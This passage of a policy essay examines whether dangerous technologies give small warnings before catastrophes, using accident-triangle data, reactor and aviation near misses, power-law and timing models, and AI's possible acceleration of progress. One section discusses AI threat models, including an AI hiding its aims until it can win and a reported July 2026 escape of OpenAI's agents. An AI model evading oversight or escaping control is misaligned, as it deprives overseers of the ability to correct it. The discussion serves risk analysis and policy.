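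The Patriot Act's sunset clause is a better example. In 2001 Congress set sixteen of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline forced members to vote again when they were under less pressure, but after short extensions they still made fourteen of the provisions permanent in 2006.

Sunset clauses are most useful when a rule gives the government intrusive powers or imposes burdens that nobody had time to assess. They are riskier for bans on catastrophic technologies. If a ban lapses, the hazard again has no binding rule, and opponents only have to block renewal to make that happen. The American restriction on trials with edited embryos has this weakness because it must be renewed every year.

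A review clause keeps a rule from lapsing by accident, but officials can ignore the review's findings. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. The convention's scientific advisers mentioned the claims about novichoks in a report for the 2013 conference, yet the schedules stayed the same until after Salisbury. A stronger clause would require governments to vote on the advisers' proposed changes by a fixed date, and would keep the existing ban in force if they failed to agree.

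## Do dangerous technologies give small warnings first?

The *Eastland* nearly capsized eleven years before it rolled over, and a pilot alone in a cockpit deliberately crashed an airliner in Namibia sixteen months before the Germanwings disaster. If dangerous technologies usually give warnings like these, governments can reasonably wait for one before writing a rule. Aircraft and reactors tend to have many small failures before a large one, but a hazard that spreads by itself, or that someone uses deliberately, may give few warnings or none.

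### Accident triangles

The best-known version of the idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company in the 1930s. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, and many infer that preventing the small accidents will also prevent the large ones.

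Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports a consultant's criticism that his work was unscientific because it relied on supervisors' accident reports. Marriott argues in *Triangular fallacy* that minor and major accidents have few or no causal links, and that work on the minor ones distracts from the most dangerous activities. For example, preventing sprained ankles in a mine does not reduce the risk of a gas explosion.

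The largest recent test gives the triangle some support. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 American mines to test whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the next year by 6.6, while each reported incident without an injury raised them by 8 percent. But large mines have more incidents of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked and for the other types of incident, each disabling injury multiplied the odds by 1.37, each incident without an injury raised them by 2 percent, and two categories of less serious injury no longer predicted deaths.

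Near-miss counts also depend on what people report. In another study, Yorio found that near-miss reports rose after fatal accidents, possibly because a death makes people more willing to report. A rising count can therefore mean that a workplace has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more careful to report near misses.

### Close calls in reactors and aircraft

Nuclear regulators try to measure how close each failure came to a catastrophe. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began doing this systematically in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, although the practice had been recommended before the accident. For each failure, analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, damaging the reactor core. A failure that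 raises the chance of core damage by at least one in a million counts as a "precursor".

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 74 accident precursors at American nuclear plants from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside electricity, accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The number of small warnings is therefore a poor guide to the danger without a measure of how serious each one was.

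The Three Mile Island accident had a precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made a similar mistake eighteen months later.

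Airlines had a similar problem sharing information. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing 92 people. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects reports from pilots and controllers across the industry.

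Collecting reports is not enough if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the board's finding that aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of helicopters on two routes near the airport 4,067 times from January 2018 to February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times. Halving the distance thus cut the number of encounters by a factor of nearly 12. If each further halving had the same effect, two or three encounters would have come within 125 feet, less than twice the airliner's wingspan. This crude extrapolation suggests that a collision was foreseeable.

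The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this kind of data but did not act on it in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an earlier near miss, and that the FAA did neither. The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but Homendy said investigators found no evidence that it had done so for Washington.

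### The chance of having no warning

Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by the same factor. Let *s* be the size of the smallest event that people would notice. The chance that any noticeable event is at least *k* times that size is:

P(size ≥ k × s, given size ≥ s) = k^(−α)

The exponent α describes how quickly events become rarer as their size increases, so large events are more common when α is lower. If event sizes are independent, the same formula gives the chance that the first noticeable event is the catastrophe. On average, k^α − 1 smaller noticeable events come before the catastrophe.

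Suppose people would notice an accident that killed at least ten people, and a catastrophe kills at least 1,000, so *k* is 100. The chance of no warning is then 1 percent if α is 1 and 10 percent if α is 0.5.

| α | No warning, k = 100 | Average number of warnings | No warning, k = 10,000 | Average number of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 9 | 1% | 99 |
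| 0.25 | 32% | About 2 | 10% | 9 |

These results are encouraging because even a hazard with an α of 0.5 would usually give several warnings. They also imply that larger catastrophes have more warnings, since a wider range of smaller events can precede them. But the formula assumes that people notice every event above the minimum size, that the technology does not change, and that accidents of every size between the minimum and the catastrophe are possible.

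Nuclear accidents fit the formula only loosely. In 2017, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed the cost of more than 200 nuclear accidents and incidents. For accidents after Three Mile Island they estimated an α of about 0.55, which would make the chance of no warning about 8 percent when *k* is 100. They also found that the largest accidents were worse than the power law predicts. Moderate accidents had become less common since Three Mile Island, but the largest remained possible, so safety improvements can remove many of the smaller warnings without removing the risk of catastrophe.

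The NRC's precursor data show a similar irregularity. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that, from 1969 to 2005, 166 events had a chance of core damage above one in 10,000, 26 above one in 1,000, five above one in 100 and three above one in ten. The counts fell by factors of 6.4, 5.2 and 1.7, whereas under a power law they would fall by the same factor at each step. With only three events above one in ten, this could be chance, but analysts extrapolating from the smaller events would have expected fewer severe ones.

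### Hazards that can skip the small accidents

Some hazards have a threshold below which nothing happens. Methane explodes in air only at concentrations between about 5 and 15 percent, so a mine at 4 percent methane does not have a small explosion that warns of a larger one. Miners can still detect the danger with a gas meter, but they have to know what to measure.

Hazards that spread by themselves have a threshold too. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, the expected number of cases from one infection is:

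1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

If each case infects *R* other people on average, one initial case leads to an average total of two cases when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. When *R* is above 1, the outbreak can grow until immunity or control measures stop it, but it can also die out by chance if the first few patients infect nobody. The same pathogen can therefore cause either a handful of cases or a pandemic.

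These two separate size classes make the power-law calculation unreliable. Suppose 95 percent of a pathogen's escapes from laboratories infect fewer than twenty people, 5 percent cause a pandemic, and nothing happens in between. The first escape then has a 5 percent chance of causing a pandemic, whatever the pandemic's size. Suppose also that an analyst has seen only small escapes, one in a hundred of which infected ten people or more. Under a power law fitted to that pattern, α is 2 and the chance of an outbreak 10,000 times the minimum size is one in 100 million. The true chance is five million times higher. Even twenty small escapes in a row would be weak evidence that a pandemic is unlikely, because such a run would happen 36 percent of the time.

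Deliberate attacks are different again because the attacker chooses the size and has reason to hide any rehearsal. The first nuclear attack, on Hiroshima in August 1945, is still the deadliest, and the only earlier nuclear explosion was a secret test three weeks before. Attackers sometimes fail at first, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its biological attacks, but nobody recognised those attacks in time for them to serve as a warning.

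### What laboratories and missile warning systems have shown

After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore in September, in Taiwan in December and in Beijing the following spring. The infections in Singapore and Taiwan did not spread, but in Beijing nine people fell ill and one, the mother of a laboratory worker, died. China issued binding regulations on laboratory safety in November 2004, and Singapore's law on dangerous pathogens took effect in January 2006. These are the best examples of governments making good use of small accidents, although the epidemic had already given both governments a reason to act.

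A probable escape in 1977 was much larger. An H1N1 influenza virus reappeared after about twenty years and spread around the world, mainly among people too young to have immunity. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950. A virus that had kept circulating would have accumulated many mutations, so this one had probably been stored in a freezer and released by either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one estimate, about 700,000 people died. Nobody has established the source, and the outbreak led to no treaty on laboratory safety. Accident triangles suggest that small accidents come first, but this escape, the largest suspected, came a quarter of a century before the small SARS infections.

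Nuclear weapons have produced many warnings but no small nuclear war since 1945. In November 1979 a training scenario loaded by mistake made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack, and fighter planes took off before officers confirmed that the alarm was false. A faulty chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. The United States moved its testing away from the live warning system, but false alarms led to no treaty limiting weapons ready for immediate launch. The public did not learn of Petrov's decision until the 1990s, so it could not have caused a shock at the time.

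### Why people misread near misses

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about near misses chose riskier options than those who did not.

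Dillon and Tinsley found that those participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, and suggest that this feeling comes from associations with past outcomes rather than from calculation. Better statistics may therefore not be enough to make officials more cautious.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

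People can reasonably feel safer after a near miss if a backup system prevented the accident, because they have learned that the backup works. But when a helicopter misses an aeroplane only because one of them happened to be a few seconds late, all they have learned is that the two can collide. At Reagan National, controllers routinely relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Homendy said that the repeated success of this practice made it harder for a busy controller to notice when it was failing.

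Organisations can counteract this habit. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over other goals and stressed a project's significance. The NRC's method also helps, because it requires analysts to calculate what could have happened even when the outcome was harmless.

### The anthropic shadow

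The historical record may make extinction look less likely than it is, because people can only look back on histories in which humanity survived. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow".

Let *P* be the chance of a catastrophe over some period, and *Q* the chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. Among histories with survivors, the share that contain a catastrophe is:

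P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, is 50 percent and the probability that it causes extinction, *Q*, is 90 percent. Out of 100 histories, 50 have no catastrophe, 45 end in extinction and five have a catastrophe with survivors. Only five of the 55 surviving histories, or 9 percent, contain a catastrophe. Survivors who took 9 percent as the true rate would underestimate the risk of catastrophe by a factor of more than five.

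The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases our estimates. He argues that a dangerous world is less likely to contain survivors, so our survival is evidence that the risk is lower. A century with no catastrophe has a 50 percent chance under the hazard above and a 99 percent chance under a safer one, so observing such a century nearly doubles the odds in favour of the safer hazard. But if we take our survival for granted, the chances become 91 and 99.9 percent, and the odds rise by only about a tenth.

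The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Even if Thomas is right, a quiet century only doubles the odds in this example, which is weak reassurance. The anthropic shadow also matters little for accidents that leave almost everyone alive, such as plane crashes. Nuclear false alarms and the Cuban missile crisis are also on record, so researchers can learn from how close these events came to war as well as from the absence of war.

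### Will AI give a useful warning?

Some people who work on AI safety expect a serious but survivable incident before any catastrophe. AI abilities are uneven, so a system might be good at hacking but bad at judging whether it could get away with it. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with aims its developers would remove might act early and clumsily instead of waiting until it could succeed. On this view, a public failure would also help politically, because legislators find it easier to respond to an event than to a prediction.

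The sceptical case appears in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A clear disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker system, and people might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent system would have noticed the deception.

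The difficulty of tracing harm to AI would make this problem worse. An engineered pathogen might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. A cyberattack is easier to trace to AI, but its victims may conclude that they need more AI for defence.

The same page cites COVID-19 as a warning that governments failed to use, since experiments that make viruses more dangerous were still largely unrestricted in August 2025. The American funding restrictions of July 2026 have since weakened this example, although they came more than six years after the outbreak began. The page does say, however, that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were already prepared to propose one. It compares this to the American invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the September 11 attacks gave them an opportunity. Both sides therefore have a reason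 to prepare before an incident.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives each side some support. It showed that alarming behaviour can appear in systems that people can still stop, and the sceptics had doubted that this would happen unambiguously. But governments responded mainly with voluntary measures, as the sceptics would expect. The incident also cannot settle whether a more capable system would reveal itself in the same way. The optimists compare AI failures to aircraft accidents, which range from minor to severe, while the sceptics compare a capable AI to an attacker who hides until it can win. On the sceptics' view, a quiet period would be no evidence of safety.

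They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify probable causes and redesign the spacecraft because they understood its parts. AI developers train their models rather than designing them piece by piece, and often cannot explain why a model misbehaved. That makes a faulty system much harder to repair, but a government can restrict it without a full explanation. The FAA closed the helicopter route near Reagan National about six weeks after the collision, ten months before investigators reached their final conclusions.

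## What follows if hazards mature faster than shocks arrive

A warning helps only if governments have time to turn it into a binding rule before something worse happens. Oil tankers and gas shells changed slowly enough that governments could argue for years and still regulate much the same danger. Governments might not have that time with a technology that reached hazard maturity within a decade of its first accident.

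### A model of warning and response

A simple model shows how much the available time matters. It has four inputs:

- **λ** is the average number of shocks per year from the hazard.
- **p** is the chance that a shock leads to an adequate rule, meaning one that would prevent the catastrophe.
- **R** is the response time in years.
- **T** is the number of years until hazard maturity.

A shock in the last R years before maturity comes too late, so governments can use only the shocks in the first T − R years. On average, λp(T − R) of those lead to an adequate rule. If shocks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one such rule is:

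P(rule in force in time) = 1 − e^(−λp(T − R)) if T is greater than R, and zero otherwise

The table sets p at 0.3 throughout. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured λ or p for these hazards, so the differences between rows matter more than the percentages.

| Scenario | λ | T | R | Chance of a rule in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 74% |
| Fast technology, rare shocks | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 14% |
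| Fast technology, frequent shocks | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 53% |
| Fast technology, frequent shocks, response time halved | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 68% |
| Everything five times as fast | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 74% |
| Fast technology, rare shocks, instant response | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 26% |

The slow technology and the fast one with frequent shocks both produce five shocks on average before maturity. The fast one is still more dangerous because a five-year response takes up half of its ten years to maturity, compared with a tenth of the slow one's 50. A fixed response time therefore reduces protection even when shocks become more frequent in proportion to the technology's speed. If the response also becomes five times as fast, the chance returns to 74 percent.

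But a faster response can't make up for a lack of warnings. With one shock a decade and ten years to maturity, even an instant response gives a chance of only 26 percent. A slower response lowers the chance further. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force about nine years after Halabja, and setting R to nine years reduces the chance for the fast technology with frequent shocks from 53 to 14 percent.

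### The argument that AI could compress decades into years

The main argument for expecting such short timescales comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that once AI systems can replace human researchers, the world will probably make a century of technological progress in less than a decade, unless governments and companies agree to slow down.

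They estimate that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 percent a year. They reason that this growth adds little to the world's research while AI's contribution is small, but that once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at something like the AI rate.

Progress would not grow as fast as effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and use up the easy discoveries. Allowing for both problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, where the computing power used to train AI stops growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own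 development, research effort still grows ten-million-fold.

The size of that margin depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. In a footnote, they try a different formula, in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for results. With this formula, ten million times the effort makes progress only about thirteen times faster, before accounting for discoveries getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

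MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the faster progress to include weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals and machines that could build almost any structure atom by atom. Governments would have to deal with several of these at once, and human decisions would not speed up to match. They calculate that if the century after 1925 had taken ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the crisis, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been very different and much riskier.

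### Evidence from outside software by late 2026

A century of progress in a decade would begin only after AI matched human researchers, so current data cannot confirm it or rule it out. The data can show which kinds of work have already sped up.

AI does not yet seem to boost AI research enough for progress to accelerate on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9 percent and rising. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario doesn't need such a feedback loop, so this objection to their argument isn't decisive. A more serious objection is that AI systems might become much better at improving AI without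 becoming equally good at biology or engineering, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their model.

Mathematics has sped up. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 722 manuscripts written by a model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems. Software has checked many of the proofs, but the others may contain errors. DeBardeleben also examined a public table of 126 records in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Between January and October 7, people replaced records 192 times, changing 80 of the entries. He cautions that the timing does not prove AI was responsible.

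Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, so their field is a poor guide to others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that disciplines will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can automate checking their results. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly argues that AI can propose unlimited physical measurements but cannot supply the result of one that nobody has made.

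Drug development involves both kinds of work. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, Novo Nordisk said that AI had cut the number of rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four, which together would reduce 64 weeks of work to 12. Novartis said that getting from the start of a project to a drug candidate now took 18 months to two years on average, down from three years. These are companies' accounts of their own success, but several firms reported similar gains.

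The effect on the whole process is much smaller. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, so the Novartis reduction of 12 to 18 months would shorten the total by 7 to 15 percent. CNA also reports that researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing in March, up from about 117 eight months earlier. *AI for life science*, a Business Times article for investors, reported that about 175 AI-originated programmes had entered human trials so far and that none had been approved in the United States. Their molecules passed the first phase of trials far more often than conventional ones but did little or no better in the second.

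This is good evidence against a tenfold acceleration in medicine so far. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because nobody needs a regulator's approval to make one. An attacker would still have to do difficult laboratory work, but could skip the years of trials that protect patients.

AI has also started to change some of that laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed bacteria. The result shows that AI's biological designs can work outside a computer. These viruses do not infect people, and the result does not show that AI could design one that does.

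Forecasters were sceptical of compressed progress even in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among skilled general forecasters. They answered before most of the advances of 2026, so these figures may now be too low.

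The evidence shows large time savings in work done on a computer and modest savings in work that has to wait for experiments or patients. But T in the model is the time one particular hazard takes to mature, so a weapon that depends mostly on design could mature quickly even if technology as a whole did not.

### Could AI also speed up the response?

AI could help officials compare proposals, draft legal text and analyse how a rule would work, but these tasks take up only part of the response time. If a five-year response consists of one year of drafting and four years of negotiation and ratification, and AI cuts the drafting to a month, the chance of adopting a rule in time rises only from 53 to 59 percent for the fast technology with frequent shocks.

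The remaining four years are harder to shorten because they depend on who has authority and what those people will accept. DeBardeleben argues that AI can improve the analysis behind an official decision, but that authority and public legitimacy must come from an institution. Fixed procedures also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator must announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days in advance, and that the meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

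AI might make agreement easier if it helped governments check compliance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could agree to restrictions on their automated militaries that each could verify, or let an AI system they both trust enforce a treaty. This could remove the objection to inspectors that held up the chemical weapons and test ban negotiations. However, each government would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the system, and nobody has yet built one that rival governments trust.

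Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection could give governments more time by delaying hazard maturity, which depends on whether society could recover from an attack. If these defences postponed maturity from ten years to fifteen, the chance of binding rules arriving in time would rise from 53 to 78 percent with frequent shocks. Better detection could also expose incidents like Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release, which went unnoticed.

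Britain is trying this approach. In autumn 2026 its government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the companies' contributions are mainly credits for using their models and computers.

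The evidence from drug development suggests that vaccines will still have to wait for trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiled masks and ultraviolet lights that kill airborne germs, neither of which depends on knowing the pathogen in advance. Defence may be harder against other weapons, such as drone swarms, which they think currently cost much less to build than to stop.

Governments could also slow the technology directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a cap on how quickly a company may scale up a technology, which officials adjust as they learn more. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, but doing so may be irreversible. Waiting is a safer way to learn, but it delays the benefits. In the paper's model, an adjustable cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case when regulators don't know how the company learns. A cap would lengthen T, but it would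 itself be a binding rule that governments would have to adopt in time.

### What the model leaves out

The assumption of a constant rate of shocks is probably the least realistic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two firms that can race or pause, instead makes the risk of disaster depend on how far the more advanced firm's technology is from safety. The timing model can also use a changing rate, λ(t):

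P(rule in force in time) = 1 − e^(−p × S), where S is the sum of λ(t) from year 0 to year T − R

Suppose shocks become steadily more frequent, from none at the start to one a year in year ten. The average over the decade is still 0.5 a year, but three-quarters of the shocks come in the second half, when a five-year response would be too late. The chance of getting a rule in time falls from 53 to 31 percent. If early, clumsy versions of the technology cause most of the trouble and the rate falls steadily from one a year to zero, the chance rises from 53 to 68 percent. People who disagree about whether AI will fail visibly while it is still weak are partly disagreeing about which of these patterns to expect.

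Shocks may also cluster, as the American oil spills of 1989 and 1990 did. If frequent shocks come in groups of five, with one group a decade on average, the chance of a rule drops from 53 to 14 percent when the public treats each group as a single event. It drops to 34 percent when each shock keeps its own 30 percent chance of producing a rule.

The same opponent can block a rule after every shock. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons before the anthrax letters and kept that position afterwards, and a second attack might have had no more effect. Suppose that any shock would produce a rule for 30 percent of hazards, and no shock would for the rest. The chance of a rule in time is then 30 percent for the slow technology and 28 percent for the fast one with frequent shocks. On this assumption, more time and more shocks add little, and most of the danger comes from opponents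 whom shocks do not persuade.

The model also treats each hazard separately, although governments can reuse what they learn. The guidelines the IAEA wrote after Three Mile Island shortened the response to Chernobyl, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already covered the novichok that poisoned the Skripals. Such reuse would raise p or reduce R. But hazards that mature together compete for officials' attention. Even without that competition, if four independent hazards each have a 53 percent chance of getting a rule in time, the chance that all four get one in time is 8 percent.

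Finally, nobody knows T. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers, also assumes for convenience that a dangerous period starts on a fixed date. Its main conclusions change little when that date moves, but the timing model is much more sensitive to T. If a hazard with frequent shocks is equally likely to mature in four years or in sixteen, the chance of a rule in time falls from 53 percent to 40, even though the average is still ten years, because a five-year response comes too late for a hazard that matures in four.

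### Will leaders wait for a shock that could kill them?

Some people who worry about AI reply that the historical record is misleading because politicians were unlikely to die in past disasters, such as oil spills or leaks from pesticide plants, and so could wait to act. If leaders believed that the first AI disaster could kill everyone, they would have the same reason as everyone else to act before it happened, and might treat the technology as they would treat a threat of war.

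To include this possibility, let *f* be the number of adequate foresight rules per year that enter into force without a shock:

P(rule in force in time) = 1 − e^(−λp(T − R) − fT)

For the fast technology with rare shocks, a foresight rate of one rule in 50 years would raise the chance from 14 to 30 percent. If fear raised the rate to one in ten years, the chance would be 68 percent. This effect could therefore matter more than a fivefold increase in warnings, provided leaders would behave this way.

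Mirror life is a useful test because a shock may be impossible before the hazard matures. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that governments cannot watch the technology develop and manage the harms as they appear. Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adds that containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. If so, λ in the model is zero, and only foresight can produce a rule in time.

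Governments have so far done little about mirror life. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* on July 31 that governments had not yet set out policy responses. They overlooked the American funding policy from three days earlier, though it falls short of a legal ban. One possible explanation, which would support the reply, is that few leaders have heard of mirror life, so they have not yet had a chance to fear it.

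Scientists have shown more restraint than governments have required. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes their voluntary moratorium to five conditions. Researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, their field was small, and its pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first. Companies and governments have invested heavily in AI, so leaders who feared the technology would have to give up much more than those scientists did.

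The early history of nuclear weapons is the hardest case for the reply. Some scientists and officials understood what an atomic bomb could do years before anyone exploded one. The American government responded by building one, partly because it feared Germany would do so first. In 1946, after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed eliminating nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted international controls in place before they gave up their bombs, the Soviets wanted a ban first, and the talks failed. Leaders who believe a technology could destroy them may still race to build it if they think a rival will.

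## Preparing rules before a shock, and acting without one

Governments can complete some of the six steps between a shock and a rule before the shock happens. They can draft the text, agree on a quick way to tighten an existing treaty, collect reports of near misses and decide what will make them act. This work mostly shortens the response to a shock, but some of it can also help produce a rule when there is no shock.

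### Three crises and a proposal for AI

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that binding global rules on AI are close to impossible for now because the United States and China each want an advantage over the other and private companies hold most of the information and money. A crisis could weaken these obstacles by making the consequences of inaction worse and by letting a few officials act without the usual approvals. The opportunity would be short, so governments should prepare for it. The paper bases its advice on three earlier crises.

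The response to the 2008 financial crisis is the main success. All the major economies had failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, which gave governments similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how the trouble spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to intervene. Governments then replaced a committee, the Financial Stability Forum, with the stronger Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

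In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but international rules changed little because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify what states should not do in cyberspace, but acknowledge in a footnote that the UN norms in question date from as early as 2015.

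COVID-19 is the cautionary case. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and governments disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The conditions for success come from the same three cases, which can therefore illustrate them but not test them.

The resulting proposals address different steps. Treaty texts drafted in advance would supply the solution. National AI safety institutes with a formal role in a crisis could establish what had happened, which would help people agree on a causal story. Emergency powers that take effect under agreed conditions would let officials demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system without first winning consent.

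### Texts ready to sign and treaties ready to tighten

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments settle a treaty's scope and main obligations in advance and write the rest as modules to fit whatever crisis occurs. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that had replaced CFCs. Governments had first proposed such an amendment in 2009, so they could finish it fairly quickly once enough of them wanted it. No disaster prompted the amendment, so it is better evidence that a draft can help without a shock than that a draft helps after one.

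In the timing model, saving about a year of drafting raises the chance of a rule in time only from 53 to 59 percent for a fast technology with frequent shocks. If the prepared draft is also better than one written in a hurry, raising each shock's chance of leading to an adequate rule from 30 to 40 percent, the chance of a rule in time rises to 70 percent. Preparing a draft may therefore help more by improving the rule than by saving time.

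Preparing rules in advance cannot replace consent, as the anthrax letters and Fukushima showed. The paper also recommends leaving difficult questions about enforcement and burden-sharing until governments are ready to adopt the text. That makes a draft easier to agree on, but it risks leaving the hardest question unresolved, as it still is in the Pandemic Agreement.

A treaty that governments can tighten later saves more time, because they give part of their consent before the shock. Members of the Montreal Protocol can speed up existing cuts without ratifying again, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can add chemicals to its lists in a similar way. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol added new gases, so it needed ratification and took just over two years to enter into force. But governments usually reserve the quick procedures for technical changes, and are unlikely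 to let others use them to impose a costly new ban.

### Near-miss reports

Reports of near misses can supply evidence for the first two steps, attention and a causal story, without anyone dying. Airline investigators examine close calls without assigning blame, and banking rules treat near misses as data about risk. AI has no widely adopted equivalent, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

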